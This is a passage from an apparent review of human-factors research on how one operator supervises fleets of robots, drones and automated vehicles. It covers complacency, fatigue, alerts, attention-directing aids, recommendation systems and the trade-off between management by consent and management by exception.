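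Situation awareness was best with five cars, and monitoring was best with five to seven. People with only three cars tended to micromanage them and often called for help when a car did not need it. According to the article, participants could handle a temporary surge to nine cars without a significant drop in performance, but Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) reports that performance "dropped considerably" at nine, and recommends five. These could both be true if performance fell in the sample, but 24 people were too few for the drop to be statistically significant.

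The university reports an average response time of 13 seconds to a possible problem, after which another person would still have to take over the car. Thirteen seconds would be slow for an imminent collision but may be quick enough for a car stuck safely behind a parked lorry.

*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) describes the same experiment in more detail. Each trial lasted 15 minutes, and each car produced a situation that might call for help about once every ten minutes. Someone supervising three cars therefore faced one roughly every three minutes, and someone supervising nine faced one about every 67 seconds. Even the lightest condition was much busier than Hart's, and the trials were much shorter than a normal shift.

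The display showed how long each car had been stopped, a message giving the car's reason, and a coloured border that turned amber after ten seconds to draw the operator's attention. Bogg and Birrell sometimes left out the amber signal, expecting people to miss more cars that needed help. Instead, people called for help more often without it, whether or not the situation was designed to need help. The signal seems to have reassured them that the car had detected the stop, which reduced unnecessary calls but also some that might have been needed. However, Bogg and Birrell only left the signal out at a car's last event in a trial, so part of the difference may be due to time.

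The longer a car stood still, the more likely participants were to call for help (a correlation of 0.83 across events). More than half of the unnecessary calls concerned cars that had stopped to pick up or drop off passengers, and participants complained that they could not see how the pick-up or drop-off was progressing. Bogg and Birrell attribute these calls to a bias towards action and the discomfort of leaving something unresolved. Uncertainty alone may explain them, since a longer stop is also better evidence that something has gone wrong.

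People followed the cars' messages closely. They called for help 92 percent of the time when a car requested it, and left the car alone 94 percent of the time when it did not. The second figure combines routine stops, where leaving the car alone was right, with cars that were stuck but had not requested help. Only people's responses to these stuck cars would show whether they relied on the messages too much, so the combined figure is weak evidence about complacency.

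*What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (2026), a review of research on remote operation, reports that some commercial models would have one person supervise more than 30 vehicles. The Coventry results suggest that it is unrealistic for one person to watch that many constantly, though answering cars' requests for help is more plausible.

### Complacency, fatigue or boredom?

The Florida results look more like fatigue and loss of motivation than complacency. Complacency should be worst with reliable automation, but performance on the tank task declined more with unreliable automation. Students also became less willing to follow the software. Their performance recovered at the end, when they could see that the drones had nearly finished their routes, which suggests that they still had some capacity and had been making less effort. The researchers think that both depleted attention and reduced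 effort were involved, and that extra effort at the end made up for the depletion.

Hart's participants were clearly bored, and the videos show that they were distracted. But with one new target an hour, a reasonable operator could look away often, so their distraction was not necessarily complacency. In the Coventry experiment, participants supervising three cars intervened too much. None of these experiments clearly reproduces the 1993 result in a fleet, although none was designed to do so.

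A better experiment would change one condition at a time and see whether checking improves. The three explanations lead to different expectations:

| Change | If complacent | If tired | If bored |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short rest | Little improvement | Improvement | Perhaps a brief improvement |
| More interesting work on other tasks | Less checking of the automation | Further decline | More alertness, though perhaps not to the automation |
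| A noticed automation failure | More checking for a while | Little lasting improvement | A brief improvement |

The conditions can overlap, so no single row is enough to tell them apart. An experimenter could also give two groups the same long record of successful automation, but let one group rest before a vehicle fails silently. If both groups missed the failure equally often, fatigue would be unlikely to explain the misses. If only the unrested group missed it, complacency alone would not explain the result. Including some vehicles without automation would also help, because a tired operator should neglect both kinds, while a complacent one should mainly neglect the automated vehicles.

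Researchers would need to record how long it has been since the operator last looked at each vehicle, and compare that time with a checking interval they chose beforehand. Having operators rate their boredom and sleepiness every half hour would show whether either rose before they began checking less often. Some failures should also happen while the operator is looking at the vehicle, to reveal lapses that an eye-tracker would miss.

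## Do aids that direct the operator's attention help?

Software can draw an operator's attention to a vehicle that they would otherwise neglect. Some aids only raise an alarm, while others also recommend or choose the robot to serve next. With both kinds, the operator works out what is wrong and what to do about it. Such an aid is worth having if it saves more attention than it takes to follow, which the aid that predicted busy periods for drone operators did not do.

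### Robots that report their own faults

Suppose an operator glances at each of eight robots once a minute, for two seconds. The glances take 16 seconds of every minute, or 27 percent of the operator's time, and the operator nearly always finds nothing wrong. If the robots can detect that they are stuck and report it, the operator can do something else until a report arrives. Robots may still have to queue for the operator's help, but their problems should no longer go unnoticed the way they did in the four-drone simulation.

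The operator then depends on the reports, and robots will not detect every fault. The formula for the best checking interval gives a rough estimate of how many checks the reports can replace. If robots report 90 percent of their faults, the operator can wait about 3.2 times as long between checks and make 68 percent fewer of them. If robots report only half, the operator can wait about 1.4 times as long and make 29 percent fewer checks. Operators can adjust their checking this way only if they know how reliable the reports are.

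*Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, by Lewis, Chien and colleagues, describes two experiments on such reports, run at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. In the first, 30 people each supervised six simulated robots that followed set routes through an office building, searching for disaster victims. When a victim appeared on a robot's camera, the participant had to select that robot and mark the victim's position on a map. Participants also had to find failed robots and steer each one by hand to the next point on its route.

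Each participant did three 15-minute sessions. One had no fault reports, so participants had to spot failed robots on the map or in the camera views. Another had an open list showing the state of every robot, and participants could choose from it. The third showed failed robots one at a time, in the order they failed, and revealed the next only after the participant had dealt with the current one.

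| Total time per session, in seconds | No reports | Open list | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed robots not yet selected | 1,210 | 933 | 1,120 |
| Victims on camera, robot not yet selected | 1,559 | 1,303 | 1,548 |

The totals exceed the length of a session because several robots or victims could be waiting at once. The open list cut the time failed robots waited for attention by 23 percent compared with no reports. People also responded sooner to victims, presumably because they spent less time looking for failures. Still, they found no more victims and rated their workload about the same.

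People responded to victims no faster with the one-at-a-time display than with no reports. Every failure took about the same effort to fix and the order made no difference, so this display should have worked as well as the open list if software could direct people's attention from robot to robot without adding to their mental workload. Lewis and colleagues call this assumption the attention scheduling hypothesis.

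### Which robot to serve first

The order of repairs matters when some take longer than others. Suppose three robots fail together and need 10, 20 and 60 seconds of help. If the operator repairs them from shortest to longest, the robots are working again after 10, 30 and 90 seconds, an average of 43 seconds. In the opposite order, the average is 77 seconds, although the operator does the same amount of work. Doing the shortest repair first also completes the most repairs in a limited time, but a robot that needs a long repair may wait indefinitely if short repairs keep arriving.

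The second Pittsburgh experiment used this rule. Another 30 people supervised eight robots with four kinds of failure. Lewis and colleagues had timed the repairs beforehand with ten other people. Robots that had vanished from the map took longest to repair, while those that had a frozen camera or were stuck against an obstacle were among the quickest. Each person used the open list, a queue in order of arrival, and a queue that put the shortest repair first.

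| Average per session | Open list | Order of arrival | Shortest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures repaired | 17.8 | 15.7 | 17.0 |
| Victims on camera but not marked | 15 | 11 | 13 |
| False victim marks | 1.13 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Total seconds from selecting a robot to marking its victim | 389 | 583 | 478 |

The shortest-first queue should have produced the most repairs unless people with the open list were already following the same rule. It did somewhat better than order of arrival but no better than the open list. People with the open list reported more frustration. They also missed more victims, perhaps because choosing robots took their attention away from the cameras. But when they selected a robot with a victim in view, they marked the victim sooner, which Lewis and colleagues take as a sign of better situation awareness. The first experiment offers little evidence on this point because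 its text and summary table give opposite results for the same measure.

People may have done worse with the queues because they could not choose the robot and so were less prepared for the switch. Or the software may have sent them to distant robots, whose surroundings were unfamiliar. Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested the second explanation in *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots* by measuring the distance between each robot a person selected and the one before it. In the first experiment, the average was 22.7 units with the one-at-a-time display and 23.1 with the open list. In the second, the averages for the three displays ranged from 42.6 to 45.4, with no reliable difference. The queues therefore did not send people noticeably farther than they went by choice.

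This makes distance an unlikely explanation, though the measure combined switches to repair robots with switches to look for victims, which could hide a difference confined to repairs. Lewis and colleagues do not identify the cause. Besides choosing the robot for the operator, the queues hid the other failures, while operators with the open list could see them and plan ahead. A fairer test of directed attention would show every failure and highlight the one to serve next.

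### Recommending a robot or imposing one

In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2010) ran much the same comparison in the maze game, where performance had stopped improving at about six robots. With eight robots, people tended to send too many into the maze and then, in the last minute, had to pull some out carrying nothing. Only 3 of 16 players made the sensible choice to leave some robots unused. Better choices about which robot to serve should therefore have raised their scores.

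The researchers built a model from recordings of these players and used it to find a better plan. For each of the eight minutes, the plan ranked the kinds of robot that might need attention. For example, it might put rerouting a robot already in the maze ahead of sending in another. With 24 possible rankings per minute, there were about 110 billion plans, so the researchers searched by repeatedly combining and altering the best plans found so far. The model predicted that following the chosen plan would raise the average score by nearly three points.

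Twelve new people then played three versions of the game with eight robots. In one version they chose robots themselves, in another they chose with the software's recommendations highlighted, and in the third they clicked a "Next" button and the software chose for them. The predicted gain did not appear. Average scores were lowest when the software chose, although the differences were far from statistically significant.

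When the software chose the robot, people spent about 1.6 seconds longer on each one than when they chose for themselves, apparently because they first had to work out what it was doing. If an operator served robots 40 times in the eight-minute game, the delays would total 64 seconds, or 13 percent of the mission. Once the researchers put the longer times into the model, its predictions fitted the results. They had already corrected the model for a new computer with a more sensitive mouse wheel, which cut the average time for a map search from 20 seconds to 15. Even a seemingly minor equipment change can therefore make a plan based on such a model outdated.

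The automatic version lowered people's workload ratings, but eight of the twelve liked it least, and eight liked the highlighted recommendations best. With the highlights, their choices matched the plan about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent without them and 30 percent for random choices. Some said the highlights helped them notice robots they would otherwise have missed, although most did not think the recommendations were ideal or important.

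Crandall and colleagues conclude that such models should guide operators' attention, not dictate it. Their results are stronger evidence against dictating attention than for guiding it, because the highlights did not reliably improve scores either. Guidance still lets an operator ignore a bad recommendation, which matters most outside the laboratory, where conditions change more than they did in the experiment.

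### False alarms and missed faults

An alarm can sound when nothing is wrong or stay silent when something is. Designers often have to trade one error for the other, because a more sensitive alarm catches more faults but also reacts to more harmless events. False alarms weaken compliance, the tendency to respond when the alarm sounds, so operators respond more slowly or not at all. Missed faults weaken reliance, the tendency to leave the system alone while the alarm is silent, so operators go back to watching the raw data and have less time for other tasks.

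Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control*, tested this distinction in two experiments with 32 and 24 people, including some licensed pilots. Participants navigated one simulated drone while searching for targets and monitoring its systems. False alarms were associated with worse handling of system failures, and missed faults were associated with worse performance on the other tasks. The two effects were relatively independent. Which error is worse may therefore depend on whether the priority is handling faults or performing the other tasks, although earlier research often found false alarms more harmful.

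When faults are rare, false alarms are hard to avoid. Suppose software checks each of 12 robots once a minute, and one check in 1,000 coincides with a fault. If the software catches 95 percent of faults but wrongly raises an alarm in 1 percent of checks on healthy robots, the operator will get about seven false alarms an hour and a real one about every hour and a half. Only about 9 percent of the alarms will be real, even though the software is right in 99 percent of checks. An operator may therefore be right to finish another job before responding, unless a real fault is dangerous enough to justify the interruptions.

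In *Attention allocation for human multi-robot control*, Chien, Lin and colleagues (2018) studied missed faults with a team of six robots in the Pittsburgh rescue simulation. They divided 48 people into four groups, which differed in whether the robots reported 90 or 50 percent of their failures and whether people saw the open list or a queue with the shortest repair first. Overall, people repaired more failures when the reports were more reliable.

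When the reports were less reliable, people with the open list selected robots from the camera views more often, which is expected if missed faults weaken reliance on the reports. They also marked a larger share of the victims that appeared on camera, whereas in the drone experiments missed faults were associated with worse performance on other tasks. The screen layout may explain the difference, because the camera views showed both victims and failed robots, so checking for one could reveal the other. People did not necessarily find more victims with less reliable reports, since reliable reports kept the robots moving and brought more victims into view.

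With the shortest-first queue, the reliability of the reports made little difference. Chien and colleagues consider this stability an advantage, but their hidden Markov model of people's actions suggests that people with this queue worked mainly from the cameras at both levels of reliability. An aid that people seldom use will also give stable results, because its errors can do little harm. The queue may still have saved some effort, since when the reports were reliable, people with the queue rated their workload lower than people with the open list did.

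### Watching the warnings instead of the robots

An accurate warning can also narrow what the operator looks at. In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) had 22 people monitor three or six simulated robots on a map, with and without warnings in a list beside it. Every five seconds, one robot began to drift off its planned path. Six seconds later, it either corrected itself or stopped completely, unless the participant had already redirected it. Each of the four combinations of robot count and warning condition lasted two and a half minutes. The analysis left out one person who chose not to intervene.

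Warnings helped most with six robots. People redirected stray robots about two seconds sooner, and the typical number of complete stops fell from two to none. With three robots, people responded about one second sooner, but the number of stops did not fall reliably. Even with six robots, warnings added only about 170 points out of a possible 9,000, because most stray robots had been losing only half their points for a few seconds.

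More than half the participants said that when they had warnings, they used the map mainly to steer robots back, not to monitor them. One went straight to each warning and lost sight of the other robots. Another started by watching the robots but soon found it easier to watch for warnings. Bahodi and colleagues worry that this weakens situation awareness and suggest putting the warnings on the map.

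That concern is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it, because the researchers did not measure what people knew about the robots they had stopped watching. Looking only at the list was also a good strategy in this game, since the warnings identified every stray robot. The danger would arise if a robot strayed without a warning after a long period in which every warning had been correct. That situation would resemble the 1993 complacency experiment, with the warning list in place of the automated engine monitor.

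### What draws the eye without an alarm

A robot's actions also attract attention, sometimes when it isn't needed. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) describes a tool that records where people look and then helps them explain why. Twelve people watched eight minutes of recorded video from two robots doing household tasks or searching a hallway. Each robot had three camera views. Afterwards, participants replayed some of the moments when their gaze had moved and explained why they had left one view and why they had moved to the other. A language model then suggested patterns in these explanations, and participants could correct its suggestions.

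The researchers scored each activity by dividing its share of the gaze shifts away from the other robot by its share of the time. If gripping took up 10 percent of the time but drew 20 percent of these gaze shifts, it would score 2. Fine gripper movements and purposeful actions scored above 1, while driving and standing idle scored below 1. One participant described feeling bored when a robot got stuck and paying attention again when it seemed to have found something new. This is a problem for a supervisor because a stuck robot may need help, while a busy one does not. Alerts could therefore be most useful for robots that have stopped doing anything interesting.

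People differed in which actions drew their gaze. Their agreement was 0.24 overall on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), but between 0.54 and 0.70 among people who had watched the same kind of scene. The setting therefore seems to matter a good deal, but each person saw a different combination of clips, which makes personal habits hard to isolate. Participants also had to speak to the robots as they watched, which may have changed where they looked.

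Their explanations are also uncertain. One participant could not tell whether the tool had helped them to remember or made them "fake remember". Zhou and colleagues want designers to use the results to adapt robots' behaviour to a particular operator, but have not yet tested whether this improves supervision.

### Cues through touch

A supervisor's eyes are usually busy, so a cue through another sense might compete less with the main task. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a vest with 40 small vibrating motors. Eighteen people monitored a simulated car or drone while up to three other vehicles closed in on it. A vibration on the back indicated the direction of each approaching vehicle. In the drone scenes, a vibration on the chest or abdomen showed whether the approaching vehicle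 was above or below the drone.

Participants used the screens alone, the vest with the screens off, or both. After each trial, they rated their workload and situation awareness. The awareness score adds ratings of understanding and available attention, then subtracts a rating of how demanding the situation was.

| Cues | Awareness, car | Awareness, drone | Workload, car | Workload, drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
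| Screens | 21.28 | 15.98 | 4.74 | 5.44 |
| Vest | 23.69 | 21.52 | 4.64 | 5.53 |
| Both | 25.45 | 21.52 | 4.81 | 5.79 |

Awareness ratings were reliably higher with the vest than with the screens alone, and workload did not differ reliably. Wang and colleagues conclude that touch can improve awareness without adding to workload. But an experiment with 18 people could easily have missed a small increase, and average workload ratings in the drone scenes were slightly higher with the vest.

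Participants also reported the number, direction and order of the hazards, but the published comparison uses their own ratings of awareness, not the accuracy of these reports. The vest also handled much of the task by giving correct directions, so it is unsurprising that people found the situation easier to understand. They monitored only one vehicle at a time, whereas a fleet supervisor would also need to know which vehicle a vibration concerned. The researchers had already replaced sweeping vibrations with simple pulses because the sweeps were confusing when there were several hazards.

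### The cost of interruptions

Every alert interrupts the operator, if only briefly. Dahiya, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks*, measured the effect of interruptions on 39 people who watched recorded camera feeds from either four or nine robots. Participants had to report robots that had stopped, were circling on the spot or were turning from side to side. Each person worked for two minutes without interruptions, two minutes with related interruptions and two minutes with unrelated ones. In the related interruptions, they answered questions about another robot that might be faulty. In the unrelated ones, they copied out a short message to a colleague.

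Interruptions did not reliably change the share of faults people reported or how quickly they responded. People with nine robots reported a smaller share of faults than people with four, whether or not they were interrupted. Workload ratings did rise with interruptions, especially with unrelated messages. With nine robots, the increase from related interruptions was not statistically significant.

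The response times leave out much of the harm an interruption could do. If a robot failed while someone was busy with the other task, timing started only when that person returned to monitoring. For example, if a robot failed 15 seconds before the person returned and they noticed 5 seconds after returning, the recorded response time would be 5 seconds, even though the robot had been in trouble for 20. The results therefore suggest that people can resume monitoring quite well after an interruption, but not that robots are safe during one.

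The robots were also faulty about 30 percent of the time, so on average nearly three of the nine needed attention at any moment. An operator returning to that display would soon find a fault wherever they started looking. In a real fleet with rare failures, the operator might have to check many healthy vehicles before finding the one that had stopped. Dahiya and colleagues recommend limiting secondary tasks, especially unrelated ones, to keep workload down.

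### When an alert saves attention

Alerts save the operator time when they replace more checking than they cause. The operator with eight robots spent 16 minutes of every hour glancing at them. Alerts that caught 90 percent of faults would reduce this to about 5 minutes, saving 11. If each false alert took 20 seconds to check and recover from, about 33 false alerts an hour, or four per robot, would cancel that saving. If the alerts caught only half the faults, 14 false alerts an hour would cancel the smaller saving.

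This calculation assumes that the operator was already checking the robots properly. For someone who was neglecting them, an alert adds work but may still be worthwhile because it prevents a long wait. The calculation also treats all interruptions as equal. A robot that has stopped somewhere safe can usually wait until the operator finishes the current job, so its alert could appear silently in a list. An alert about an imminent collision has to interrupt at once, and frequent interruptions for less urgent problems will make people slower to respond to collision alerts.

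An alert that identifies the robot, its location and the fault is easier to understand than a flashing light. Software that moves the operator straight to a robot may save the time spent choosing one, but the operator may then lose that time working out what is happening there. For ordinary faults, the experiments support using an open list with recommendations that the operator can ignore, though mainly because imposed choices did no better and people disliked them.

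Alerts help least when the operator can already see the problem. With only three robots on the map, people noticed a stray one almost as quickly without a warning as with one, and the warnings did not reliably raise their scores.

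## Do aids that recommend or take decisions help?

Some aids go beyond alerts and propose an action, such as a new route for a drone. Some wait for the operator's approval, and others act unless the operator objects. Either way, the operator has to judge a plan but doesn't have to make one. This helps more when judging a plan is much quicker than making one, and when operators keep judging plans carefully after most of them have been right.

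### Approving and vetoing with up to four drones

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception. McCarley and Wickens describe the experiment in *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*. Participants supervised one, two or four simulated drones on preplanned routes. They had to find three enemy targets and one friendly one, avoid enemy fire and respond to events. Some participants managed the events by hand, while others had an aid that was right 95 or 100 percent of the time.

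Mission efficiency (enemy targets destroyed per missile fired) was highest with consent, and about the same with exception as with manual control. People also rated their situation awareness highest with consent. When the aid was imperfect, they noticed more of its false alarms with consent than with exception.

The workload results favoured exception in one respect. NASA-TLX ratings rose with the number of drones under manual control and under consent. A second rating method showed higher workload under manual control than with either kind of aid, and higher workload under consent than under exception when the aid was imperfect. But people with the veto missed more of the imperfect aid's false alarms, so they may have found the job easier partly because they were checking less. A lower workload rating is therefore not enough to show that an aid is helping.

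Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2004) ran two further experiments, and neither reproduced the advantage of consent. In the first, people supervised two or four drones while an aid recommended new routes and helped to process camera images. The aid was right 75 or 98 percent of the time on images and 75 or 100 percent on routes. Under exception, it acted on an image after 40 seconds and on a route after 15. People processed fewer images and made more errors when the aid was less reliable, but their results did not differ consistently between consent and exception.

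The time limits may explain why. People with the veto often carried out the aid's recommendation themselves before the software could, especially when they had only two drones, so they were in effect giving consent. The second experiment therefore used four drones and included shorter limits of 15 seconds for images and 10 seconds for routes. When people had the veto, the shorter limits raised workload ratings and worsened performance on both tasks. People also worked fastest in this condition, apparently because they felt they were racing the software.

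Suppose four recommendations arrive together and each takes 10 seconds to check. If the software acts after 40 seconds unless the operator objects, the operator can check all four in time. If it acts after 15 seconds, the operator can check only one, and the software carries out the other three unchecked. If the software must wait for consent, the operator checks all four, but the last drone waits 40 seconds. The choice between consent and exception therefore matters much more when several vehicles need a decision at once than when the operator has time to spare.

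The two studies might disagree because they differed in time pressure, but they also used different tasks and levels of reliability. The 2004 experiments had no manual condition, so they cannot show whether either kind of aid was better than none.

### When checking takes longer than doing

An aid can add to the operator's work if its recommendations are hard to verify. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) reviews later US Air Force experiments on this problem. In one, people planned routes for one or three drones at three levels of automation. Planning took longer when automation was high, because people spent time checking the imperfect aid's routes.

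A simple calculation shows when this happens. Suppose that planning a route by hand takes time M, checking the aid's route takes time C, and the aid is right with probability p. If the operator catches every wrong route and replans it by hand, then:

average time per route = C + (1 − p) × M

An aid saves time only if checking its answer takes less time than doing the task by hand multiplied by the probability that the aid is right. If a route takes 40 seconds by hand and the aid is right 80 percent of the time, a check has to take less than 32 seconds. A 35-second check would raise the average to 43 seconds, because the operator would still have to redo one route in five by hand. An operator who stopped checking would save 40 seconds on every route, but one route in five would be wrong. Busy operators therefore have a strong reason not to check an aid when checking is slow.

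An aid can also affect tasks it does not perform. In another of the Air Force experiments, people repeatedly assigned new imaging jobs to drones and then rerouted the drones to do them. The researchers set the automation for each step to low or high. People completed both steps faster when the two levels were similar than when one was high and the other low. In a busier follow-up experiment, people also performed several tasks better when the levels were similar.

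Ruff and Calhoun attribute this to mode errors, in which people act on a false belief about what the automation is doing. For example, someone who has just approved an automatic assignment might expect the software to handle the route too. High automation also improved performance on a separate image-analysis task, probably by leaving people more time for it. A designer would miss both effects by testing each aid on its own.

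### One software agent in charge of the robots

RoboLeader is a software agent that directs a team of less capable robots for a human operator. The operator gives it goals, and it plans the robots' routes. This should leave the operator free to watch for threats and communicate with others.

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) summarises the earlier RoboLeader studies. In a 2010 experiment, people finished missions sooner with RoboLeader but detected no more targets than without it. In a 2013 study, giving RoboLeader more autonomy did not always improve situation awareness or performance, and performance sometimes fell at the highest level of autonomy. So people did not reliably use the attention that RoboLeader freed for the tasks it was meant to help with.

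Complacency may explain the results at high autonomy, but people may also have accepted RoboLeader's plans because they knew too little to dispute them. Wright and colleagues note that the earlier studies could not distinguish between these explanations. If lack of information was the cause, people should judge the plans better when they know the reasons for them.

### Reasons for a recommendation

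Wright and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In the first, 60 people each led a simulated convoy of three vehicles: their own, a drone and an uncrewed ground vehicle. Icons on a map marked possible hazards along the planned route, such as fog or enemy activity. When the convoy approached a hazard, RoboLeader recommended a detour, and the participant accepted or rejected it. Meanwhile, participants watched camera feeds for threats and answered questions from their commanders.

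Each person completed three half-hour missions with six recommendations in each. Two of the six were wrong, and people could recognise them from commanders' messages reporting whether a hazard was real or had cleared. The level of automation was always management by consent, but the explanations differed between groups. One group of 20 received only the recommendation. Another also received the reason for it. A third received the reason and was told how old the underlying information was, such as one, four or six hours.

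| Average per person | No reason | Reason | Reason and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Correct recommendations rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Seconds taken to accept a wrong recommendation | 8.04 | 6.09 | 7.90 |
| Seconds taken to reject a wrong recommendation | 7.47 | 7.49 | 8.14 |
| Mental demand rating | 74.75 | 79.75 | 72.50 |
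| Trust rating, from 12 to 84 | 58.55 | 54.40 | 61.60 |

People who received only recommendations accepted 54 percent of the wrong ones. Giving a reason for each recommendation reduced this to 19 percent, but giving both the reason and the age of the information raised it to 44 percent. Six of the eight people who accepted every wrong recommendation had received no reasons.

The reason probably helped by giving people a specific claim to check. Someone told that RoboLeader's new route is meant to avoid fog can look for a message that the fog has cleared. Without that reason, they would have to work out which recent messages matter.

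It is less clear why showing the age of the information did harm. Wright and colleagues suggest that the extra detail was ambiguous and began to overwhelm people. A six-hour-old report of fog, for example, may be out of date or still correct. But the ratings do not suggest overload. Overall workload did not differ reliably between the groups, and neither did pupil size or eye fixations, which the researchers could analyse for 12 people in each group. People who saw the age of the information reported less time pressure and frustration than those who saw only the reason. They may have dealt with the ambiguity by leaving the decision to RoboLeader.

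Decision times are also hard to interpret. The researchers expected people to take longer when they had more to read, and treated unusually quick decisions as a possible sign of complacency. Across all recommendations, the groups averaged 7.6, 7.5 and 8.1 seconds, with no reliable differences. The reason-only group accepted wrong recommendations fastest, although it made the fewest such errors. Only 11 of its 20 members accepted any, so its average time for these errors may reflect only its least careful members.

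The people who judged RoboLeader's recommendations most accurately, those who received only the reason, gave it the lowest usability ratings and trusted it less than people who also saw the age of the information. The people who saw both scored higher on questions about their surroundings but accepted more than twice as many wrong recommendations. A buyer who chose a version by users' ratings or their awareness of their surroundings could therefore choose the one that led to worse decisions.

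In the second experiment, the map also showed possible hazards on the alternative route. Giving reasons for a recommendation then had little effect on whether operators accepted it complacently. Adding the age of the information again seemed to encourage complacency, since performance fell and decisions became quicker. Individual differences, such as spatial ability and scores on a complacency questionnaire, mattered more than in the first experiment. Reasons may be most useful to operators who cannot compare the options themselves.

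The first experiment may not reflect how people supervise real fleets. The researchers had told participants that the alternative route was at least as safe as the original, so people had little to lose by accepting an unnecessary detour. Some of what the researchers counted as complacency may therefore have been reasonable. The simulation also paused while people made each decision, whereas a fleet supervisor's other vehicles would keep moving.

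### When the operator's judgement improves the outcome

RoboLeader's recommendations were right 12 times out of 18 in the first experiment, so an operator who approved them all would have scored 12. The group given no reasons averaged 14.1, and the group given only the reason averaged 15.7. Human judgement clearly helped, but RoboLeader's six wrong recommendations left operators plenty to correct.

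The same judgement could do harm with a more accurate aid. People who received only the reason rejected 81 percent of wrong recommendations and about 9 percent of correct ones. If those rates stayed the same with an aid that was right 95 percent of the time, the operator and aid together would be right only about 90 percent of the time, so approving every recommendation would be better. The two approaches would do equally well if the aid were right about 90 percent of the time.

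This calculation gives both errors equal weight. If accepting a wrong recommendation were ten times as harmful as rejecting a correct one, human judgement would be worthwhile until the aid was right about 99 percent of the time. People would probably also reject fewer recommendations as the aid improved. Still, a company cannot assume that adding human approval makes a reliable system safer. It needs to know how often its operators reject correct recommendations as well as how often they catch wrong ones.

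### The cost of an explanation

Reading explanations takes attention away from the vehicles they describe. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) describes a first design that displayed a detailed box whenever a drone changed its behaviour. Among 26 students who tried it, 83 percent could not understand or verify all the events that happened at once. The researchers then limited the detailed box to cases when the software's confidence was low. Otherwise, a short label beside the drone gave the event and the drone's response.

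Seven people with drone experience tested the new design by watching five recorded missions of about 90 seconds each, and 78 people without any, recruited online, watched one mission each. In two of the missions, two drones changed their behaviour at the same time. Among the inexperienced viewers, 64 percent understood both changes when the explanations were short, compared with 48 percent when they were detailed. About 16 of these viewers watched each mission, so the gap is only two or three people.

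The longer explanations did not raise workload ratings. The median was 86 with short explanations and 84.5 with detailed ones. It was 66 and 72.5 in two missions where only one drone changed its behaviour, and 74 in another mission with two events where viewers did not need to compare the map with the video. The number of events and the need to look back and forth between the map and video seem to have affected workload more than the amount of text. Detailed explanations may therefore reduce understanding without making people feel busier.

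Simultaneous events also reduced checking. More than 80 percent of the inexperienced viewers looked at a drone's video, or wanted to, when only that drone reported something. When two drones reported something at once in the missions with a false report, only about 20 percent said they had looked at both videos. This evidence is useful for fleets because it concerns whether people tried to verify the software, although it relies on what they remembered doing.

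Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. Inexperienced viewers answered 23 percent of questions about the mission correctly when a drone mistook an object for a person, compared with 62.5 percent when another drone correctly detected mist. Five of the seven experienced viewers also believed the drone had found a person. But every mission included some explanation, so the experiment cannot show what people would have believed without one. People who watched the mistaken drone's video also complained that they could not make out objects in it, so some may have accepted the software's answer because they could not check it.

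### An adviser for six drones

Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, tested an aid that suggests what the operator should do next. The operator supervised six simulated drones searching a town for missing people. The drones flew search patterns and used image-recognition software to look for targets, but the operator had to confirm each sighting, deal with stuck drones and adjust the search settings.

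The researchers first recorded people doing this without help. They then varied the recorded actions to create about 1,000 artificial missions, keeping the time each operator had taken for each action. A machine-learning model used these missions to estimate how much a given action would help over the rest of the search. During a real session, the software listed the possible actions, estimated the value of each and displayed up to three of the best, which the operator could ignore.

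Another group then completed two scenarios with the adviser and two without. With the adviser, they found 20 percent more targets and searched 26 percent more of the area. Overall workload ratings were almost the same, at 57.5 with advice and 58.9 without. The evidence is stronger for the increase in area searched than for the increase in targets found. The latter was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which can detect improvement but not harm.

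The adviser seems to have helped partly by reminding people to change the search settings, which they otherwise neglected. They made an average of 6.75 changes with it and 2.25 without it, and 4.25 of the 6.75 came directly from its advice. This may be why it did better than the software that chose which robot to serve in Crandall and colleagues' maze. A new search setting can keep improving a drone's work for many minutes, whereas each move to another robot interrupts the operator.

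Some of these changes could also reduce how much the operator checks. The adviser could recommend raising the confidence that the image software needed before a drone alerted the operator. This reduces false alerts, but drones can also fail to report people who appear less clearly in the images. Barr and colleagues did not give participants deliberately wrong advice, so the experiment does not show whether they would have noticed it. On average, participants thought they could manage 7.5 drones with the adviser and 6.8 without it, but they never tried more than six.

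### Does more automation make failures worse?

The usual argument against highly automated aids is that they improve routine work but leave people less able to cope when the aid fails. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but situation awareness and performance during failures got worse. These harms were most likely when the automation selected an action rather than only analysing information.

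The 2002 drone experiment fits this pattern only partly. When the aid was imperfect, management by exception involved less work than management by consent, and people caught fewer of the aid's errors, as expected from the meta-analysis. But management by exception did not improve routine efficiency over manual control, the expected benefit of more automation. The operators in the four-drone experiment who left firing to the software, and then let it attack withdrawn targets, are another example of people missing errors when more is automated.

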